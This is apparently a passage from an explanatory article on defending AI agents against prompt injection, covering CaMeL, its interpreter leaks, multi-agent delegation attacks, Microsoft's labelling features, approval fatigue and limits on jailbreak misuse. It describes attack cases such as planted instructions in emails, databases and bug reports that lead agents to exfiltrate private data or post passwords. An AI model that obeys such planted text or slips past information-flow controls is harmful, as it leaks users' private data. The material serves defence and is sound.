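Meta wants a person to supervise any agent that needs to read untrusted text, access private data and communicate with outside systems. Copilot could do all three in January 2025. Microsoft could have prevented the theft by keeping outsiders' emails away from the model, keeping the company's files away from it, or stopping its answers from contacting outside servers. The last option would probably have inconvenienced users least.

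The rule is coarser than CaMeL because it applies to whole sessions instead of individual values. An assistant that has read one stranger's email can't both use private files and send messages in that session, even if the email is irrelevant to the message. Agents can sometimes switch between permitted pairs. For example, an agent could research a topic on the web and then permanently give up outside communication before opening the company's files.

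The NCSC's advice is the most general. David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a program with powers of its own that someone else can trick into misusing them. He recommends that organisations:

- treat prompt injection as a residual risk that no product can remove
- use ordinary software, not another model, to limit what the system can do
- give a model that is reading someone's text no more power than they would give that person
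- log failed tool calls, since attackers usually have to practise
- avoid using a language model at all if they can't accept the remaining risk

The third recommendation would have been enough in the Copilot case, since no company would let a stranger search its files. The last recommendation has no real equivalent in the advice from companies that sell agents.

### When the enforcing program has gaps

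These protections depend on the interpreter being written correctly. Garby and colleagues examined CaMeL's interpreter and found several ways for information to escape its tracking. In one, a secret could leak through a step that the program skipped, because the interpreter updated the tags only for steps it carried out. In another, each retry after a blocked action could reveal a little more of a secret, because the retry loop ran outside the interpreter. Placing an untrusted value inside a longer piece of text could also make the interpreter treat it as trusted.

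These are ordinary software bugs, so a programmer can find each one in the code and fix it, which nobody can do with a jailbreak in a model's weights. Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language for agents and used the proof checker Lean to prove that its tracking has no gaps of this kind. Randori, which they built in that language, resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks across three models.

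Both of those attacks succeeded on the same task, in which the user asks the agent to read a file and make the payment it describes. The attacker had replaced the file's contents. Randori's planning model can mark a source as trusted in advance, and here it marked the file. Without that permission, Randori blocks the attack but can't do the genuine task either. No rule about sources can resolve this, because the user has told the agent to follow the file's instructions. The CaMeL paper treats this case as outside what the system is meant to prevent.

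Peters-Gill and colleagues found a different gap, which appears when agents delegate work to each other. They connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL with its policies off: one read a database of job applicants, one sent messages, and one coordinated the other two. The user wanted a summary of the applicants sent to a colleague, but an instruction planted in the database made the messaging agent also send the data to an outside address. Each agent had followed its own rules, but the coordinator had included text from the database in its request, and the messaging agent treated the whole request as coming from its user.

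The remedy is to make agents send instructions and data separately, and to have the interpreter reject any instruction that contains tool output. In the tests with several agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time on average without CaMeL, 0.2% when CaMeL protected each agent separately, and never with the new version.

CaMeL checks each action just before it happens, so it may block step nine after the agent has carried out the first eight. CaMeLoT, by Nikolaou and colleagues, turns the plan into a diagram of every path the program could take and checks the rules on all of them before anything runs. It can also enforce rules about order, such as requiring approval before the agent cuts a computer off from the network. When a plan breaks a rule, the planning model receives the path that broke it and tries again. The method simplifies loops, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

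Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen are harder to protect. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) extends CaMeL to them, but the agent still has to decide where to click from what it sees. Fake on-screen notices got past the additional checks, which couldn't reliably catch them without also rejecting many real notices.

### Use in commercial products

By mid-2026 Microsoft had begun adding these ideas to its products, but only as experimental features. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced that developers could add source and privacy labels to agents built with its Agent Framework. In June the company described optional support in a GitHub coding assistant, though this support covers only some tools so far.

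Microsoft's version can be less strict than CaMeL. In one setting, the main model reads the untrusted text itself and may well be deceived by it. Microsoft describes an agent that sorts bug reports, one of which contains hidden instructions to open a file of passwords and post the contents publicly. The model opens the file and tries to post the passwords, but the software blocks the post because its rules forbid making private data public. Because the model reads the text itself, the agent can change its plan as it works, which CaMeL doesn't allow. But once the agent has read anything untrusted, the software treats the rest of the run as untrusted unless the developer removes that text.

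Other designs also try to recover some of the function that CaMeL loses. *ToolFence* (2026) lets the agent choose each step after seeing the last result, as agents usually do, but restricts the details of each action, such as who may receive a payment. The paper reports far less delay and computing than with CaMeL. OpenAI's guide for companies, *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), makes the related point that a valid login may get an agent into a system but doesn't establish which actions the agent is authorised to take there.

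### Loose policies and tired users

Even a sound interpreter will enforce a bad policy. If a developer forgets to label a tool, Microsoft's Agent Framework treats that tool's data as trusted and public. Microsoft has asked developers whether it should reverse that default. Reversing it seems wise, because a forgotten label would then cause a visible failure instead of a hidden gap. The GitHub software labels everything from a private repository as trusted, which is convenient but probably offers little protection from a hostile colleague or a stolen account.

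Users can also make an agent easier to deceive by leaving too much of the task open. Ma and colleagues sorted requests by how precisely they specified the work. Without any defence, GPT-4o-mini followed the attacker's instructions in 87.5% of cases when the user had left the choice of action to outside text, for example by asking the agent to do everything on an online to-do list. The rates were 63.9% and 43.3% for the two more precise kinds of request. A fixed plan should help, because the planning model can't write steps for tasks it hasn't seen, but it doesn't always prevent the problem. When Garby and colleagues told CaMeL, with its policies off, to follow the instructions in a file, the planning model sometimes wrote a program that could carry out whatever the file said, which gave control back to whoever had written the file.

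The usual safeguard against a doubtful action is to ask the user for approval, but users get tired of being asked. Suppose an agent asks for approval 20 times a day and an attacker is behind one request a year. The user will approve about 7,300 genuine requests a year and will probably stop reading them long before the malicious one arrives. The Air Force had the same worry about inspectors who search for rare cracks and never find any. Willison mentions Troy Hunt, a well-known security researcher who fell for a fraudulent email while jet-lagged.

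Confirmation prompts would work better if they were less frequent and more informative. Microsoft suggests asking only when an action would reveal information to someone new, and telling the user where the untrusted data came from. A policy can also remove the need to ask, for instance by allowing payments to saved payees up to a set amount. That amount then limits the loss if the user misses an attack.

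### When the text itself is the harm

These designs work because a deceived agent has to act before it can do harm, and software can block the action. By contrast, if a chatbot gives someone instructions for making a weapon, the harm is done when the answer appears. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) distinguishes attacks that only produce unsafe text from those that change what an application does. CaMeL addresses the second kind but not the first, because it trusts the user, who is the attacker in the first kind.

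If a designer also required permission to display an answer, the policy would have to judge what the text means. Source tags wouldn't help, because the dangerous knowledge comes from the model's training, not from a suspicious email. Judging meaning requires a classifier, and classifiers such as those on Claude have flaws that nobody can list.

A developer can still limit the consequences of jailbreaks without finding every one, either by restricting who uses the model or by leaving dangerous knowledge out of it. In a safety case for misuse, access limits reduce the number of attempts, and removing knowledge reduces how much the model helps each attempt.

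In that case's invented example, 20 attackers a year caused 380 added deaths with an unguarded model and 80 with safeguards that slowed them down. If identity checks instead kept 18 of the 20 away from the model, the other two would cause 38, even with a perfect jailbreak. The number of jailbreaks doesn't affect this comparison, which depends entirely on how well the checks work.

Checking identities is difficult, as the order to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 showed. Stricter checks would also shut out people with good reasons to ask, such as a chemistry student who has no institution to vouch for them. An approved user may be dishonest or have their password stolen. Access limits also stop protecting an answer once someone copies it. A company can cancel an agent's permission to make payments, but it can't take back instructions that someone has posted online.

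A compromise is to limit access by subject, as Anthropic does when it exempts vetted customers from its classifiers. The classifiers still have to recognise the subject, so a jailbreak that disguises the subject also gets around the access limit.

Leaving knowledge out of a model is closer to what CaMeL does, because it limits what the model can reveal when deceived. It works for every user and every prompt, even after someone has downloaded the weights. It is also easier to test than resistance to jailbreaks. A developer can switch off the model's refusals and ask it directly, which avoids the hardest part of red-teaming, finding a way around those refusals. However, a wrong answer doesn't prove that the knowledge is missing.

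Deciding what to remove is difficult. Facts about how a virus spreads are useful for making vaccines as well as weapons, and a model that is good at general biology may be able to work out some of what its developer left out. The approach looks close to hopeless for cyberattacks, because repairing a flaw takes much the same understanding as exploiting it.

Removing knowledge from a model also protects less once the model has tools. An agent with a search engine can look up the missing facts, and a user can paste them into the conversation. The model can then explain and apply them, a skill its developer can hardly remove without making the model worse at legitimate science. Knowledge removal is therefore most useful for specialised material that is hard to find elsewhere and few legitimate users need.
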